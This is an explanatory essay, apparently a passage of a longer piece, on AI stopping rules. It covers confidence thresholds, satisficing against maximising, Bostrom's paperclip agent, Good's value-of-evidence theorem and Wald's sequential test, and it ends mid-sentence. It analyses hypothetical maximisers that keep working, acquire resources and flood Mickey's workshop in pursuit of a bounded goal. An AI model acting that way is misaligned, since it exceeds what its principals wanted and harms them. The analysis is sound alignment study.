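# When should an AI system declare its goal accomplished? Confidence thresholds, premature success and the incentive to gather more evidence

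## What does it mean for an AI system to treat its goal as met?

An AI agent is a program that takes actions in pursuit of a goal that someone has set for it, such as booking a flight, repairing a piece of software or moving an object with a robot arm. When it stops because it judges the job done, it relies on evidence that can be wrong, such as a camera image, a test result or a record in memory. Its design therefore determines how confident it must be before it stops. The designers may have chosen a number for this, or left it implicit in the way the system works.

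Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, often discuss the question through a scene from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse, as the sorcerer's apprentice, enchants a broomstick to fill a cauldron with water, and the broomstick goes on carrying buckets until the workshop floods. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, adds a deadline of 1pm and turns Mickey's order into a utility function, a rule that gives a score to each way things could turn out:

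U = 1 if the cauldron is at least 90% full by 1pm
U = 0 otherwise

This goal looks modest because it covers only one cauldron on one morning, and the broomstick gets no extra reward for filling a second cauldron or for making the first one fuller.

The broomstick has to choose its actions before it knows how they will turn out, so it needs probabilities as well as scores. The probability that an agent assigns to a claim is its credence in that claim. To get the expected utility of a plan, the agent multiplies the score of each possible outcome by its credence that the plan will lead there, and adds up the results. With only two scores, 1 and 0, the sum is short:

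E[U | plan] = 1 × P(at least 90% full | plan) + 0 × P(less than 90% full | plan) = P(at least 90% full | plan)

For this broomstick, in other words, expected utility is just the probability of success.

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility. Nate Soares, then executive director of the alignment research group MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), illustrated this with a simpler version of the cauldron example in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome* (2017). In the transcript that MIRI published, the broomstick runs a program that searches the available actions for as long as time allows and outputs the best it has found, so a maximiser in this sense need not be perfect. Soares found two separate faults in the program. The first is that Mickey's scoring function leaves out most of what Mickey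 cares about, such as a dry floor. The second, which is the relevant one here, would remain even if Mickey had no other concerns. Soares's slides, *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, express it as an inequality in which a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance. The score cannot exceed 1, but a maximiser tries to raise the *expected* score, so it prefers any action that would raise it slightly to stopping. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point in the Stanford lecture behind MIRI's *AI Alignment*, saying that a utility function with the values 1 and 0 does not imply a finite amount of effort. Nick Bostrom's well-known argument about an AI that makes a fixed number of paperclips and never finishes counting them relies on the same point.

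The alternative to maximising is older than the worry. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, argued that there was no evidence that people facing complicated choices perform the calculations that maximising requires. He suggested that they may simply sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory, as someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and anything less as not. In his Nobel lecture of 1978, Simon described the procedure: the chooser forms an aspiration as to how good an option should be, searches, and takes the first option that reaches that level. He called this satisficing, and an agent that chooses this way is a satisficer. (Someone who stops searching because more search would cost more than it returns is still maximising, with the cost of search included in the sum. Simon's satisficer does not need to estimate that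 cost.)

The word "satisficing" has since come to describe both utility functions and ways of choosing between plans. Arbital calls the cauldron's U a "satisficing utility function" because no outcome can be better than satisfactory. The broomstick that floods the workshop has exactly that function, but it is a maximiser. Whether an agent is a satisficer depends on how it chooses between plans. Arbital's satisficing broomstick treats any plan with an expected utility of at least 0.95 as acceptable, carries one out, and does no more.

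### Two thresholds and two probabilities

The satisficing broomstick's instructions are to fill the cauldron at least 90% full with at least 95% probability. The 90% is an outcome threshold: it defines how much water is enough, and someone with a measuring stick could check it without knowing anything about the broomstick. The 95% is a confidence threshold, the credence at or above which the agent treats its goal as met. Here, the broomstick must be at least 95% sure that the water has reached the 90% line.

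The two thresholds are easy to confuse, partly because requiring more confidence often means adding more water. Suppose the broomstick's only evidence of the water level is a gauge whose errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two percentage points. When the gauge reads 90%, the broomstick's credence that the cauldron is at least 90% full is only 50%, since the true level is as likely to be below the reading as above it. At a reading of 92%, the credence is about 84%. To be 95% sure, the broomstick has to pour until the gauge reads about 93.3%, and to be 99.9% sure, it has to pour until the gauge reads about 96.2%. Mickey's target is still 90%. The extra water is a safety margin against gauge error, and a more accurate gauge would shrink it without changing either threshold.

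The phrase "95% probability" is ambiguous in a second way. It can mean the probability, before the broomstick starts, that a plan will succeed, or the probability, after it has poured the last bucket, that the plan *has* succeeded. These differ because by then the broomstick has seen something of how the work went. Suppose a plan has a 96% chance of success and ends with a glance at the cauldron. If the cauldron looks full, the broomstick's credence in success rises to 99%, and if it looks low, the credence falls to 20%. The probability before the glance must equal the average of the credences after it, each weighted by how likely it is, so the cauldron must look full about 96 times in 100. A plan that clears a 95% threshold at the outset can therefore still leave the broomstick, about 4 times in 100, with only 20% credence that it has succeeded. An agent that checks its threshold only when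 it chooses a plan will do nothing about those cases unless the plan itself covers them.

The deadline adds a smaller complication, because at 12:40 the broomstick might be very sure that the cauldron is full but less sure that it will still be full at 1pm. Mickey's exact request determines which credence the threshold should apply to, and a careless designer could easily choose the wrong one.

### Why credence never reaches 1

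Telling the broomstick to stop when it is certain that the cauldron is full would not work, because it will never be certain. Arbital points out that a competent agent looking at a full cauldron would still consider that its camera may be malfunctioning, or that a memory fault may have left it with an inaccurate record of what it did. MIRI's transcript adds that the cauldron may have a leak, or that "full" may mean slightly above the brim. Better cameras would not settle that last doubt, because it is about what the instruction meant.

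Statisticians call the general principle Cromwell's rule. Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law*, citing the statistician Dennis Lindley, states that nobody should give an event a probability of 1 unless logic can show it to be true, or 0 unless logic can show it to be false. The name comes from Oliver Cromwell's 1650 appeal to the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

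The mathematical reason is easiest to see in odds, the credence that a claim is true divided by the credence that it is false. A credence of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, 99.9% is 999 to 1, and exactly 1 would be infinite odds. Each new observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the goal is met than if it is not. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* concludes that an agent that starts with finite odds and makes a finite number of observations, each with a finite likelihood ratio, always ends with finite odds. The broomstick's credence that the cauldron is full can rise past 99.99%, but no finite number of looks will bring it to 1.

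Designing an agent to reach a credence of exactly 1 would be a bad idea, because it needs some doubt to discover that it was wrong. A credence of 1 corresponds to infinite odds, which stay infinite when evidence multiplies them by any finite factor. A broomstick that was certain the cauldron was full would therefore stay certain even while water ran across the floor.

The exception for logic helps less than one might hope. An agent whose task is to prove a theorem is working on something that logic can settle, but "the file I saved contains a correct proof of this theorem" is a claim about a disk and a memory, and those can fail as a camera can. (Some authors, Arbital notes, would extend the rule to logical facts as well.)

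Simon's 1955 decision rule had a threshold for outcomes but none for confidence. The chooser looks for an option whose possible outcomes are *all* satisfactory, which would guarantee a satisfactory result. A chess player can sometimes find one, because the rules of chess limit the opponent's replies. The broomstick cannot find such a plan for filling a cauldron, because the cauldron might always have a crack that nobody noticed. Simon did warn that his procedure does not guarantee that a suitable option exists. Outside closed worlds like chess, a satisficer can act only if it also has a threshold for how much risk of an unsatisfactory outcome it may accept.

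### Three places to put the threshold

Writing "95%" into a design does not yet settle what the design will do, because the number can go in three places. With the cauldron they look like this:

- Stopping rule: halt as soon as P(full, on the evidence so far) is at least 0.95.
- Plan-acceptance rule: a plan is allowed if P(full | plan) is at least 0.95.
- Credence goal: U = 1 if the agent's own credence that the cauldron is full reaches 0.95, and U = 0 otherwise.

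A stopping rule is separate from the agent's goal. The broomstick's goal is still a full cauldron, and it chooses its actions as it did before, but another part of the program monitors its credence that the cauldron is full and switches it off at 95%. The rule has no effect until then, so if the broomstick chooses actions by maximising, it may do something drastic before it is switched off.

Arbital's version is a plan-acceptance rule, applied before the broomstick moves. The entry acknowledges that the rule allows a plan that floods the whole workshop, since that plan also has a 95% chance of filling the cauldron. It would also allow a plan that destroys the world after 1pm, or one that builds a maximiser to do the job. The rule covers only the top-level goal, so the 95% threshold would not apply to a subprocess of the broomstick that is trying to make its memory use as efficient as possible.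 Arbital claims only that there seems to be no endless series of plans, each more laborious than the last, that the broomstick would rate as better and better.

A credence goal makes the confidence threshold part of the goal, so the score depends on a number in the broomstick's memory rather than on the water. Filling the cauldron is one way, and normally the obvious one, to raise that number to 0.95.

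When nothing goes wrong, all three broomsticks carry some water and stop in front of a full cauldron, so an onlooker could not tell them apart. They behave differently when something does go wrong. The table assumes the simplest form of each design, in which the stopping rule and the credence goal are each built on top of a maximiser.

| Situation | Stopping rule | Plan-acceptance rule | Credence goal |
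|---|---|---|---|
| 12:10. Twelve buckets would succeed with probability 96%. Diverting a stream through the workshop would succeed with probability 99.99%. | The rule has no effect yet. The maximiser diverts the stream. | Both plans pass. Something else must choose between them. | The broomstick prefers whichever plan is likelier to leave it at least 95% sure. |
| 12:40. In a workshop with no stream, twelve buckets are in, but one spilled on the way and steam has fogged the camera. Credence: 90%. | The broomstick fetches another bucket. | The plan is complete. The broomstick stands still. | The broomstick fetches a bucket or wipes the lens, whichever is likelier to bring its credence to 95%. |
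| 12:50. Credence reached 96% at 12:45. Now there is water on the floor, and a working broomstick's credence would be 40%. | The broomstick halted at 12:45 and stays off. | The broomstick still stands where it stopped. | If the credence had to reach 95% once, the goal is met. If it must be 95% at 1pm, the work starts again. |

The fogged lens shows the difference most clearly. A broomstick whose goal is a full cauldron benefits from a clear picture only if the picture might change what it does next. If the goal is instead to reach a certain credence that the cauldron is full, a clear picture can be useful even when there is nothing left to do, because a good view of a full cauldron would raise the credence above the required threshold.

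Designers can patch some of these gaps. A stopping rule can switch the agent back on when its credence falls, and a plan can include instructions for what to do if the cauldron looks low. But the patches differ between designs and can fail in different ways, so knowing that an agent stops at 95% credence isn't enough to judge it.

### Two ways to be wrong about being done

Premature success means declaring the goal met when it is not, as when the broomstick stops at 12:45 with the cauldron only 80% full because the gauge was inaccurate. Over-verification means continuing to check or secure a result beyond what the task is worth. For example, the broomstick might spend the afternoon measuring a cauldron that has been full since noon, or pour in another forty buckets to be safe. The second error is harder to define because it depends on what the extra assurance is worth to whoever set the task,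 who would reasonably want an hour of checking for a parachute but not for a cauldron.

Raising the confidence threshold makes one of these errors less likely and the other more likely. The agent will less often stop with the job undone, but it will have to gather more evidence or do more work before it stops. If the threshold were exactly 1, the agent would never reach it.

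## Why would an agent keep checking a task it has finished?

An agent with no confidence threshold is in much the same position as one whose threshold is exactly 1. However sure it becomes that the job is done, nothing in its design counts that as sure enough. It doesn't follow that the agent would go on working, because it might have nothing useful left to do. The argument that it would go on runs like this:

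1. The goal is limited: some state of the world achieves it in full, and no other state scores higher.
2. The agent maximises expected utility.
3. Its credence that it has achieved the goal stays below 1.
4. Some action open to it would raise the chance of success.
5. It would lose nothing that it cares about by taking that action.

If all five premises hold, the agent prefers the further action to stopping. If they still hold afterwards, it prefers another one after that.

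The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early version of the argument in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He was arguing that agents with very different goals would have reason to acquire resources without limit, and in the footnote he considered an apparent exception, an agent that only wants to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use spare resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specifications, and to correct any faults. It can then repeat the tests again and again to be more certain. Bostrom accepted that the benefit of each new round would shrink steeply, but argued that the agent would keep testing, and keep acquiring resources for the tests, as long as no other action had a higher expected utility. The whole example assumes that there is no relevant downside for the agent.

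In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom raised the number of paperclips to a million. He argues that a sensible Bayesian agent, which revises its credences by the rules of probability, would never give zero probability to the hypothesis that it has not yet achieved its goal. The AI therefore keeps making paperclips past the million, in case it has somehow fallen short. Bostrom also considers a goal of *exactly* a million, which removes that option because a surplus paperclip would spoil the result. The AI can still keep checking, however. The philosopher John Danaher, who quotes Bostrom's argument in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, describes how it might build a huge computer to make sure that it has not failed in some obscure way.

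Even a tiny gain in expected utility is enough to keep an agent checking if the alternative is to stop. In Soares's example, raising the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% adds only 0.0009 to expected utility, but the agent would still choose to continue, just as it would for a gain of 0.5.

### Another bucket and another look

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, summarises the argument using the example of ten paperclips, saying that the agent will always find it more valuable to become more certain that there are ten than to do nothing. Taken literally, this describes an agent with a credence goal, meaning that it wants to be certain. Bostrom's agent wants paperclips and values certainty only as a means of getting them. The summary conflates the motive for doing more of the work with the motive for checking it.

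Suppose the broomstick assigns a probability of 0.99 to the cauldron being at least 90% full. Suppose also that one more bucket would certainly make up any shortfall. Pouring the bucket raises the probability of success from 0.99 to 1, even if the broomstick never looks at the cauldron.

Looking at the cauldron adds no water. Nor can the broomstick expect a look to raise its credence on balance, because its credence before a glance is already the weighted average of the credences it might have afterwards:

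Cr(full) = Cr(looks full) × Cr(full | looks full) + Cr(looks low) × Cr(full | looks low)

Here Cr stands for the broomstick's credence, and the bar means "given that". *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (London and Mohseni, 2025) cites a family of "reflection principles" to the same effect, under which an agent's current credence equals its expected future credence. If the broomstick expected a look to make it more confident on average, it would already have grounds to be more confident.

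So what is a check worth? Take the ideal case of a check that is never wrong. With probability 0.99 the broomstick's credence goes to 1, and with probability 0.01 it goes to 0, which averages out at 0.99. If the broomstick has no way to refill the cauldron, its expected utility is therefore 0.99 whether it checks or not, and the check is worth nothing. If it can refill the cauldron without fail, the sum changes:

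E[U | stop] = 0.99
E[U | check, and refill if low] = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1

Checking and refilling is worth 0.01 more than stopping. The whole gain comes from the one case in a hundred where the check finds a shortfall and the broomstick corrects it. In the other 99, checking makes the broomstick more confident without changing the cauldron. Bostrom mentioned corrective action only in parentheses ("if necessary"), but an agent with 32 good paperclips would have no reason to test them if it couldn't act on the result.

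Even 0.01 is too much credit for the check in the cauldron's case, since the broomstick could have poured the bucket without looking and done equally well. A check adds something of its own only if an unnecessary correction would do harm or cost something. This explains why Bostrom's two goals lead to different behaviour. Suppose the AI has a credence of 0.99 that it has made exactly a million paperclips and 0.01 that it is one short. Its expected utilities are:

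| Action | Goal: at least a million | Goal: exactly a million |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Make one more without counting | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Count perfectly and make one more only if short | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Count perfectly with no means of making another | 0.99 | 0.99 |

If the goal is at least a million paperclips, the AI gains as much by making an extra one as it could by counting. But an extra one would almost certainly ruin the result if the goal were exactly a million, and counting first is then worth the full 0.01. A designer who changed "at least" to "exactly" to stop the AI from making surplus paperclips would succeed, but would also give it a reason to keep checking its work.

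One check may not be enough, because real checks are imperfect. Suppose a test catches 90% of shortfalls, never raises a false alarm, and misses independently each time. If the AI can correct whatever the test finds, the first test is worth 0.009. If the first finds nothing, the second is worth about 0.0009, and if that also finds nothing, the third is worth about 0.00009. These are Bostrom's steeply diminishing returns. The value of another test never reaches zero, but all the tests together cannot be worth more than the AI's initial doubt of 0.01.

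### When free evidence can do no harm

In the table, counting never leaves the AI worse off than stopping. The statistician I. J. Good proved a general version of this in 1967: for an agent that maximises expected utility, free evidence never has negative value. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, explains that Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. A bettor can work out a horse's chance of winning from the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from that fact and many others. On one view of probability, each figure is correct relative to its evidence, so Ayer asked why anyone should prefer the second. Good answered that choosing with more evidence gives at least as high an expected utility. Frank Ramsey had already proved a similar result in an unpublished note, and Torsell finds another forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician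 Janina Hosiasson.

The proof compares choosing now with looking first. In the version that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, sets out, the agent can choose among several acts A, and the observation has several possible results E:

Choose now: the maximum over acts A of Σ Cr(E) × EU(A | E)
Look first: Σ Cr(E) × the maximum over acts A of EU(A | E)

Both sums run over the possible results. An agent that chooses now must pick one act for all of them, while an agent that looks first can pick the best act for each. The average of the maxima is never lower than the maximum of the averages, because the agent that looks first can still do what it would have done without looking. With a goal of exactly a million paperclips, choosing now gives 0.99, the larger of 0.99 and 0.01, and counting first gives 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1.

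The theorem gives only limited support to the argument for endless checking. It establishes that free evidence is worth at least zero, and Torsell notes that its value is above zero only if it could change the agent's choice. If the same act would be best whatever the agent saw, a maximiser is indifferent between looking and not looking, and the theory does not determine which it will do. Bostrom acknowledged this in a different footnote, where he wrote that information has no value for an agent if it will never affect any of the agent's decisions.

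Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, extends the point to agents with unknown goals. He models an agent's situation as a tree of choices and chance events. Each strategy gives a lottery, which assigns a probability to each final outcome. Free information may add lotteries to the agent's options and never removes any, since the agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney derives from this that an agent with randomly generated goals is at least as likely to accept free information as to decline it, and strictly more likely if the information adds lotteries. An agent with one known goal, such as the broomstick, benefits from the added lotteries only if one of them gives a higher chance of a full cauldron.

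Tarsney concedes that information is rarely if ever free. He thinks the theorem is still informative, just as results about infinitely repeated games are informative even though no real game goes on forever. That seems fair for a glance at a cauldron, which takes very little effort, but less so for Bostrom's huge computer.

Good's result also depends on conditions other than cost. London and Mohseni list three: the agent's acts do not alter the probabilities of the states it is uncertain about, its later choices fit its earlier plans, and its starting credences add up properly even over infinitely many possibilities. Schwarz gives examples in which free evidence does harm. In one, a reader who would enjoy a crime novel can find out who the villain is, which would spoil the book. In another, a psychologist predicts which of two boxes someone will take if they have no evidence about the contents,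 and puts $1 in that box. A note that is 90% reliable names the box with the money. Reading and following the note lowers the person's expected winnings from $1 to $0.90.

The case of the boxes doesn't apply here, because nobody is predicting which cauldron the broomstick will choose. The crime novel case has more everyday versions, because checking can disturb what the agent is checking. For example, a cook who opens the oven to see whether a soufflé has risen may make it collapse.

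An agent may also have reason not to check if it doubts its own reasoning. Sven Neth observes in *Rational Aversion to Information* that Good's proof assumes the agent is certain it will update its credences correctly. He argues that an agent without that certainty can be rationally required to turn down free, relevant information. Suppose the AI in the paperclip example has a perfect counter but a 5% chance of misinterpreting the result, taking a full count for a short one or the reverse, and acting on its mistake. If it counts, it ends up with exactly a million paperclips 95% of the time, compared with 99% if it leaves them alone. A counter that was wrong 5% of the time would do less damage, because an agent that knew about the errors could allow for them. A reading of "one short" would raise its credence in a shortfall from 1% to only about 16%, so it would rightly ignore the reading.

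Bradley and Steele (2015), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, find a further exception to Good's theorem, which does not hold for agents with imprecise credences under the plausible decision theories for such agents. An agent with imprecise credences might, for example, put the chance of success between 95% and 99% without settling on a figure.

### Which premises could fail?

The least controversial premise is that the agent's goal is limited. This premise is meant to rule out the obvious explanation for an agent that never stops, which is that its goal always rewards doing more. But a goal can be limited in some respects and open-ended in others. Soares's slides define a "Task" as a goal bounded in space, time, fulfillability and the effort required to fulfil it. Mickey's order lacks the bound on effort that would make the broomstick stop.

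The assumption that the agent maximises expected utility is much more open to dispute. Tarsney calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption", although it is standard in the literature on AI safety. Some researchers defend it by arguing that any other agent is open to sure losses, which training or competition would eliminate, but Tarsney is sceptical. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, raises a related doubt about a model in which AI agents always defer to humans because they are uncertain what humans want. One of his two objections is that AI agents might not value learning at all. If he is right, we cannot assume that a real system would want to check its work just because an ideal maximiser would. Several commenters on *Superintelligence 12* objected more simply, in the spirit of Simon, that people settle for good enough and that sensibly designed machines would too. Another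 replied that human minds are a messy product of natural selection, and that someone writing a mind from scratch could give it a single utility function. Both may be right, since they disagree about what designers will build, and the argument concerns only what a maximiser would do.

The case for credence below 1 is strong in theory, but a computer might round a credence very close to 1 up to 1. If a program stores its credence as an ordinary 64-bit number, the largest value it can store below 1 is about one part in ten quadrillion less than 1. Enough evidence would therefore round its credence up to certainty, and it would then expect no gain from further action. A designer could avoid this by storing the odds instead. Noise in the agent's estimates would matter at much lower credences. If its estimate of success varies by a percentage point each time, it cannot distinguish a 99.9% plan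 from a 99.99% plan, and it may stop or continue by chance.

Doubt also gives the agent a reason to act only if an available action would reduce the chance of failure. The possibility of a crack that the broomstick can neither find nor mend lowers its credence that the cauldron is full, but gives it no reason to act. Now suppose another bucket would fix a shortfall that has a probability of 1 in 10,000, but carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of knocking the cauldron over. A maximiser would not add the bucket, because doing nothing gives a better chance of success. A maximiser can therefore stop, and it does so when every remaining action is at least slightly more likely to do harm than good. A capable agent with many options is less likely to reach that point, since it needs to find only one action that helps on balance, such as watching the cauldron from a distance and stepping in if the level falls.

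Some agents might also keep working because they are unsure what the instruction meant. London and Mohseni prove a counterpart of Good's theorem for agents that are uncertain about their own values, showing that under broad conditions, pausing to refine those values before acting has positive expected utility. A broomstick unsure whether "full" meant 90% or up to the brim could therefore have reason to keep thinking. A broomstick whose goal was the function U would have no such reason, because U already specifies what counts as full.

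The last premise, that the agent loses nothing it cares about, is the easiest to make false. A penalty for each action, a near deadline or a second goal could each make stopping the better choice. Bostrom likewise said that an agent may prefer to know less if acquiring or storing information takes time and effort. He compared such an agent to the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. The notes in *Superintelligence 12* add that short time horizons and goals that need few resources should make large investments in infrastructure less attractive.

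Using more resources gives an agent a reason to stop only if it lowers the agent's score under its own utility function. One commenter on the reading-group guide objected that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never stopped optimising. The bill is a good reason for the owner to unplug the machine, but it gives the machine no reason to stop unless its goal takes account of the bill or of what the owner will do. Mickey's U contains nothing about effort, water or time before 1pm, so a broomstick with that goal loses nothing by working all morning, even if this harms Mickey.

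### How much does the incentive predict?

The conclusion is hard to avoid for an agent that meets all five conditions, because it follows from what maximising means. The incentive may still be very weak. If the agent has 99.9% credence in success, further work or checking can add at most 0.001 to its expected score. Even a gain that small is enough to keep it checking when the alternative is to do nothing, but if it could gain 0.002 on another task, it would turn to that first. The scenario in which an agent devotes enormous resources to recounting its paperclips holds only if the agent wants nothing else and loses nothing by using the resources.

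Danaher was unsure about Bostrom's examples for a different reason. He found it hard to say what standards to apply to far-fetched possibilities about an advanced AI, which might or might not become probable once such a system existed. Bostrom himself cautioned that knowing which intermediate goals an agent has reason to pursue does not make its behaviour easy to predict, since it may pursue them in ways nobody has thought of. Tarsney's formal results have a similar limit, because without knowing an agent's final goals one often cannot say which of its options gives it more power.

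A forecast about a particular AI system would therefore need evidence, which the argument does not supply, that the system chooses actions roughly as a maximiser does, that its goal leaves out the downsides of further work, and that it can find an action whose expected benefit outweighs its risk. Without that evidence, the paperclip examples show that a designer could create an incentive to keep checking by accident, but not how often designers will do so.

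## How much evidence does a threshold demand, and how often will it be wrong?

An AI system with a confidence threshold can stop once its confidence reaches the threshold, even if another observation would still raise its expected utility slightly. How much evidence it needs depends on its initial confidence and on how informative its observations are.

The calculation is easiest in odds, where a threshold of p becomes p/(1 − p) and each independent observation multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio. If that ratio has the same value L every time, then after n observations:

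odds = starting odds × Lⁿ

The broomstick can therefore stop as soon as

n ≥ log[ p/(1 − p) ÷ starting odds ] ÷ log L

Suppose the system starts with even odds that the cauldron is full. Its camera always reports "full" when the cauldron is full, and reports "full" one time in ten when it is not. A report of "full" is therefore ten times as probable when the cauldron is full as when it is not, so L is 10.

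| "Full" readings, with no "low" reading | Odds | Credence | Highest of these thresholds passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 0.909 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 100 to 1 | 0.9901 | 0.99 (and so 0.95) |
| 3 | 1,000 to 1 | 0.9990 | 0.999 |
| 4 | 10,000 to 1 | 0.99990 | 0.9999 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.9999990 | 0.999999 |

Each additional nine in the threshold requires one more reading. The broomstick needs only four more readings to go from a threshold that allows one error in 20 to one that allows one in a million. With a worse camera, each nine takes more readings, about 3.3 if L is 2 and about 24 if L is 1.1. Poor starting odds add only a few readings. With the original camera, if the broomstick began with a one-in-a-thousand chance that the cauldron was full, it would need five readings to pass 0.95 instead of two.

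High thresholds seem to require few extra readings here because each reading is independent of the others. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (Pawel, 2024) gives the general rule for combining batches of evidence, which is to calculate each new ratio given all the earlier data and then multiply the ratios. If fog on the lens caused the first false "full", it will probably cause a second, so the second reading adds little evidence.

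### Wald's test

The camera in the table is also unusual because a single reading of "low" proves that the cauldron is not full. Real cameras make mistakes in both directions. If the camera is instead right 90% of the time, whatever the water level, a reading of "full" multiplies the odds that the cauldron is full by 9, and a reading of "low" divides them by 9. The broomstick's credence can then fall as well as rise, and nobody can know in advance how many readings the broomstick will need.

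The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War. By the account in *Testing randomness* (2019), he designed his sequential probability ratio test in April 1943, and he published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). The procedure, as Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* sets it out, starts with a choice of two numbers, A and B, with A the smaller. After each observation, the tester works out the likelihood ratio of all the data so far:

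- If it is B or more, stop and accept that the cauldron is full.
- If it is A or less, stop and accept that it is not full.
- Otherwise, take another reading.

The test can go wrong in two ways. Let α be the probability of declaring a cauldron full when it is not, which is premature success, and let β be the probability of declaring it not full when it is, which would send the broomstick for water that nobody needs. Wald's approximate boundaries are

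B = (1 − β)/α and A = β/(1 − α)

Any series of readings that ends at or above the upper boundary B is at least B times as probable if the cauldron is full as if it is not. Summing the probabilities of all such series gives 1 − β ≥ B × α, so α can be at most (1 − β)/B. If the designer allows a 5% chance of each error, B is 19 and A is 1/19. For a broomstick that starts with even odds, these boundaries correspond to credences of 0.95 and 0.05, so a rule that declares success at 0.95 and gives up at 0.05 is a case of Wald's test.

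The number of readings varies from run to run, but its average has a simple approximation:

average readings ≈ average log-likelihood ratio at the end ÷ average log-likelihood ratio gained per reading

The quantity on the bottom is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how easily data can distinguish two hypotheses. *Wald-Kernel* (2015) notes that approximations of this kind assume that a single reading moves the total only a little compared with the distance to the boundaries. The assumption fails badly for the camera that is right 90% of the time and holds well for one that is right only 55% of the time:

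| Boundaries at credences of 0.95 and 0.05 | Camera right 90% of the time | Camera right 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Lead of one kind of reading needed to stop | 2 | 15 |
| Actual chance of a wrong verdict | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| Actual average number of readings | 2.4 | 136 |
| Average number by the approximation | 1.5 | 132 |

With the better camera, the odds go from 1 to 9 to 81 and skip 19, so the broomstick cannot stop at exactly 95% credence and stops at almost 99% instead. Statisticians call this overshoot, and *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger* (2026) gives it as a cause of the inaccuracy in Wald's thresholds. In both columns the broomstick makes fewer errors than the designer allowed, so a designer who looked only at the 0.95 threshold would overestimate how often it is wrong.

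Deciding after each reading whether to stop takes fewer readings on average, for the same error rate, than fixing the number beforehand. A broomstick that always took three readings from the better camera and went with the majority would be wrong 2.8% of the time. It would need five readings to match the 1.2% error rate of Wald's test, about twice as many as that test takes on average. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

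Their theorem concerns a choice between two exact hypotheses, and the actual water level may match neither. Suppose the level is so close to the 90% line that the weaker camera reports "full" exactly half the time. The readings then favour neither verdict on average, and the broomstick takes an average of 225 of them instead of 136. It takes the most readings when the answer matters least, because Mickey would hardly care whether the level was 89.9% or 90.1%.

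Wald's test also differs from the broomstick's stopping rule in having a lower boundary. The stopping rule has only an upper one, so a broomstick that is not yet convinced can keep looking indefinitely. Even so, it may never become convinced.

### How many declarations are false?

A designer might care about two error rates. One is the share of declarations that are false, and the other is the share of unmet goals that the agent declares met. These rates can be very different, even for the same agent with the same threshold.

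The share of false declarations depends on calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated agent has a credence of 0.97, the goal is met 97% of the time. If it declares success only at credences of p or more, at most 1 − p of its declarations can be false, which is 5% for a threshold of 0.95. This limit holds however often the agent checks the evidence. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (2009) explains that the reason for stopping does not affect the likelihood ratio, so it does not affect the probabilities that a Bayesian should assign after seeing the data.

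This guarantee holds on average across all the agent's tasks. Suppose an agent is 95% confident that it has succeeded on each of 1,000 tasks, and it is right about all of the 900 easy ones but only half of the 100 hard ones. It is calibrated overall, since 50 of its 1,000 declarations are false. But someone who used it only for hard tasks would find that half its declarations were false.

The share of unmet goals that the agent ever declares met has a limit too, which comes from a result that the mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, explain it through betting. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the cauldron is full, at odds that would be fair if it were not. With the camera from the first table, her money is multiplied by 10 whenever the camera reports "full" and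 falls to nothing when it reports "low". If the cauldron is not full, "full" comes up one time in ten, so each bet returns on average exactly what she staked:

0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 0 = 1

Her money at any moment equals the likelihood ratio in favour of a full cauldron. Since no bet makes a profit on average, no plan for when to stop can make one either. Suppose she plans to stop as soon as she has $19, and let q be her chance of getting there. Her average winnings are at least 19 × q, and they cannot exceed the $1 she started with, so q is at most 1/19. Ville's inequality is the general statement:

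P(the likelihood ratio ever reaches k, given that the goal is unmet) ≤ 1/k

*Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates the bound with a series of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most one half. The same reasoning applies to a broomstick that keeps checking whether its cauldron is full. With even starting odds and a threshold of p, the broomstick declares success when the likelihood ratio reaches p/(1 − p), so the chance that it ever does so for a cauldron that is not full is at most (1 − p)/p. At a threshold of 0.95 that is 1/19, or 5.3%, however many times it looks. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) uses the same bound for trials in which researchers examine the data after every observation.

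With other starting odds, the bound becomes starting odds × (1 − p)/p. This makes a large difference for an agent that usually succeeds. Consider 1,000 goals, a calibrated agent with a threshold of 0.95, and evidence good enough that the agent eventually recognises every goal it has met:

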